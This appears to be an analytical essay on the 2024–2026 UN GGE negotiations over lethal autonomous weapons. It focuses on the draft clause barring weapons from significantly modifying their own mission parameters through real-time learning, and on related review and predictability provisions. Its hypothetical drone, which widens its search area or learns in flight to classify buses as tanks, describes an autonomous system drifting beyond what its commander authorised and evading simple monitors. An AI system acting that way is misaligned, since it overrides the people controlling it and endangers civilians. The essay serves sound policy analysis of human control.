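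The ICRC submitted a working paper to the GGE in 2026. In September it also proposed wording on testing, which Singapore supported. Mexico accepted the ICRC's term "representativeness", which concerns how closely tests match the conditions of use.

Other states have resisted defining these weapons by their technology. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States said its definitions depended on function, not on the "sophistication of the machine reasoning", because the important issue was that people can rely on the weapons to select and engage targets. In a later submission, it added that its definition was meant to describe weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which have defended ships for decades, and that it wanted to avoid a definition that would become obsolete. In September 2026 Nigeria praised the GGE's draft characterisation as "technologically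 neutral", according to a UN transcript.

This is a good argument about definitions, because a definition that mentioned neural networks might not cover whatever replaces them. It is weaker as an argument against a specific safeguard for learning. A rule based only on function would treat two drones that do the same job alike, even if only one had changed since its tests.

The United States made a similar point about the law as a whole in September, when Russia wanted to restore a phrase stating that the law of war applies "regardless of the technology used". The American delegate replied that some rules do depend on technology, such as the CCW's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. By the same reasoning, states could do what the GGE's drafts did and write a rule about learning without making it part of the definition.

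### The clause on mission parameters

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, began circulating a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description whether or not it learns. Decision aids only inform a person's choice of target, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out, so they do not meet the description.

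One of the listed measures for keeping human judgement and control is that states should ensure a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning".

The draft does not define *mission parameters*, but the preceding item lists limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Mission parameters are different from a model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A commander might order a drone to attack tanks within the limits used earlier: a two-kilometre square, one hour and at most two missiles. If the drone extended the square to three kilometres, it would clearly have changed a mission parameter.

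The type of target is harder to classify. The recogniser could learn in flight to score buses above 0.70 while the order still reads "tanks". On a narrow reading, no mission parameter has changed and the drone is only applying the order badly. On a broad reading, the recogniser determines what "tanks" means in practice, so the drone has added buses to its targets.

The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better, since a commander who cannot rely on what "tanks" means has lost much of her control. But the wording favours the narrow reading. Another part of the draft refers to changes to a weapon's "target identification, selection, and engagement functions", which plainly includes the recogniser, but this clause does not use that phrase.

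The narrow reading is also easier to implement, because a simple monitor can enforce limits on area and missiles but not on what the recogniser classifies as a tank.

The word *significantly* allows small changes without specifying how to measure them or what starting point to measure them from. If the drone widens its square by 5% at a time, no single step looks significant compared with the one before, but 15 steps would double the width. The safeguard would be much stronger if states had to compare each change with the commander's original order.

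The phrase *without human intervention* does not specify what a person has to do to count as intervening. The operator who marked netted tanks during a flight intervened in the learning, but she did not decide to change how the drone responded to buses.

| Change | Does the December clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| The drone widens its own search area | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Its recogniser learns in flight to find tanks under new netting | Probably not, since tanks were already the target |
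| Its recogniser starts in flight to report buses as tanks | Only on the broad reading |
| Software installs an overnight update that nobody has approved | Only if the update changes a mission parameter |
| Analysts test and approve an overnight update | No, because people intervened |
| A decision aid changes how it ranks vehicles | No, because the draft covers only weapons |

Two other provisions go further. One prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. On the natural reading, a commander must be able both to anticipate the effects and to limit them. The square and the two missiles limit the harm her drone can do, but if its recogniser has been learning unchecked, she may not be able to anticipate which vehicles the drone will hit.

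Under the other provision, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This directly covers changes to the recogniser, so it fills much of the gap in the clause on mission parameters. But states can review only changes that somebody notices, and there is no time for a review during a flight.

### From January to June 2026

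On 28 January, In den Bosch discussed the December draft online with the CCW's observers, which include campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports some concern about the language on machine learning, including the word "significantly". A few participants noted that developers continuously update AI systems, and wanted the text to specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support. This would help, for example, a drone crew who still guard against a mistake that an update to their recognition software has fixed.

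Some observers also wanted the group to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A few objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them. One delegation argued that states should prohibit unpredictable systems, which is close to the ICRC's position. Observers can speak in the talks but have no part in the consensus.

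In March the group went through the whole draft. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak. The change would have mattered for systems that keep learning, because the clause on mission parameters was one of the measures for ensuring human control. A commander who relies on a recogniser that has changed without her knowledge can still act in good faith and with care, but she has less control over it than she thinks.

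The chair's next version, dated 5 June, again described LAWS as able to "identify, select, and engage a target". Delegates had argued for two years over whether to include "identify", and the chair had dropped it from an earlier draft before restoring it in December. The recogniser performs identification, the function that learning is most likely to change, so including the word keeps that function in the text's description of these weapons.

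### Which changes need a review?

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial speech-recognition transcript of part of the debate on 2 September, and some of its wording is garbled.

By then the threshold for reviewing a modified weapon was a "substantial" impact, and Belgium, Mexico and others were unhappy with the word. Britain proposed "material" because it is more familiar to legal reviewers. Mozambique agreed that this would be clearer. Ukraine did not insist on particular wording, but called the provision an important safeguard and opposed merging it with the one on new weapons.

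The choice of word could affect which updates get a review. "Substantial" suggests a large change, while "material" suggests one that matters to the legal assessment. An update that lowers a recogniser's overall accuracy from 90% to 89% hardly looks substantial. But the change is certainly material if all the new errors are ambulances reported as tanks. "Material" is therefore the better test for a learning weapon, though applying it still means testing every new version.

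In den Bosch adopted the British word in the revised draft he circulated on 3 September. He told delegates that terms such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript for that morning.

The new word did not end the disagreement. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate said that afternoon that his country could not accept the provision on modifications. Russia called one of the provisions on reviews redundant and wanted to delete it, but the transcript omits the letter identifying it. Britain pointed out that under the draft, reviewers would check whether a modification complied with the law, when the useful question was whether troops could still use the modified weapon lawfully.

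Brazil recalled an earlier American proposal that might have resolved the disagreement. It would have referred to substantial changes in the circumstances in which troops can lawfully use a weapon. This wording suits learning weapons because even a small change inside the model can alter those circumstances. For example, if a drone approved for use in smoke within 30 metres of its target needed to be within 20 metres after learning, the approval would no longer fit. The chair postponed the question so that delegations could work on the wording.

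### "Predictable", "explainable" and "traceable"

The draft discussed on 2 September also required weapons to be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable. Australia, Singapore and France wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain said that none of the last three terms has a distinct legal meaning. It said "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to the person responsible for it. Since this is close to explainability, Britain suggested that the text refer only to the latter.

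The chair's revision the next day kept "traceable" but dropped "explainable", which Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted. The United States preferred to delete the whole provision, although it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the law of war.

For weapons that learn, traceability is probably the more useful of the two. In the example of the forty updates and the bus, investigators could find the faulty update from stored versions and images, even though nobody could explain how the network worked. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed a definition of traceability that would have required such records, namely "recording, retaining, and reconstructing" a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. For a learning weapon, the definition would also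 need to cover the labels and each version of the model.

Türkiye's delegate then argued that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably" or "to the extent feasible". Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve absolute predictability, but replied that a weapon must be predictable for people to anticipate its effects. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for example when estimating harm to civilians, without being able to predict those effects.

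Türkiye was right that the standard needed qualifying, since even a recogniser that has stopped learning could not meet it in unfamiliar terrain. But the two qualifiers it suggested differ. "Reasonably predictable" sets a level that the weapon has to reach, so troops shouldn't use a learning weapon that can't reach it. "Predictable to the extent feasible" could excuse a weapon because its learning makes it hard to predict, which is when the requirement is most needed.

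### What became of the learning clause

The clause on mission parameters stayed in the draft until at least the evening of 4 September. Before the report's adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood one paragraph not to rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, that stay within mission parameters a person has already authorised. The numbering suggests that this was the paragraph in which the chair had adopted the term "material" the day before. If so, the threshold changed from "significantly" in December to something like "materially" in September.

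Delegates resumed work on the report after this statement, so the statement does not establish the clause's final wording. They adopted the report by consensus later that day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September. UNODA now lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

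Türkiye's two examples are reasonable, because a drone that learns to fly with a damaged propeller or dodge a missile can stay inside the square its commander set. But Türkiye's general formula could also cover a drone whose recogniser has begun to report buses as tanks. A person authorised the mission parameter "tanks", and on the narrow reading the drone is still working within it. No other delegation commented on this reading at the time, and one state's understanding does not bind the others.

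The chair's explanations that day give some support to the broad reading. He said a weapon falls within the text's characterisation of LAWS if people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. Although he was not discussing the clause on mission parameters, he recognised that an order to attack "tanks" leaves an important decision to the weapon, and learning can change how it makes that decision.

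Other late changes also weakened the safeguards. The chair removed a paragraph that would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations had objected to "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Germany and others regretted the removal. The revised draft would require states to avoid using learning weapons whose effects they could not anticipate, but it no longer discouraged them from building or selling such weapons.

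Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, was also worried about the list that contained the learning clause, and told the group that states could now read it as an "optional menu of measures" instead of a minimum. A state could then field a drone that redraws its own search area, and claim to have kept enough control by fitting an off switch.

### The choice left to the Review Conference

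The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In den Bosch presented the group's report a week after its adoption, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Endorsement would not make the learning clause law, because the recommendation leaves open the nature of any instrument and the result of future talks.

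In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough, and some states had already said they did not want a treaty. Türkiye told the GGE that the group's work should not be the basis for a legally binding instrument.

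At the preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of discussion would not solve anything. Russia welcomed the report but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control. Britain and China supported a new mandate without specifying that it should lead to a binding treaty.

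Under Russia's approach, each state would decide for itself whether a drone that learns in flight is still under human control. Negotiators working on Austria's protocol would have to agree whether the mission parameter "tanks" includes the software that classifies objects as tanks.
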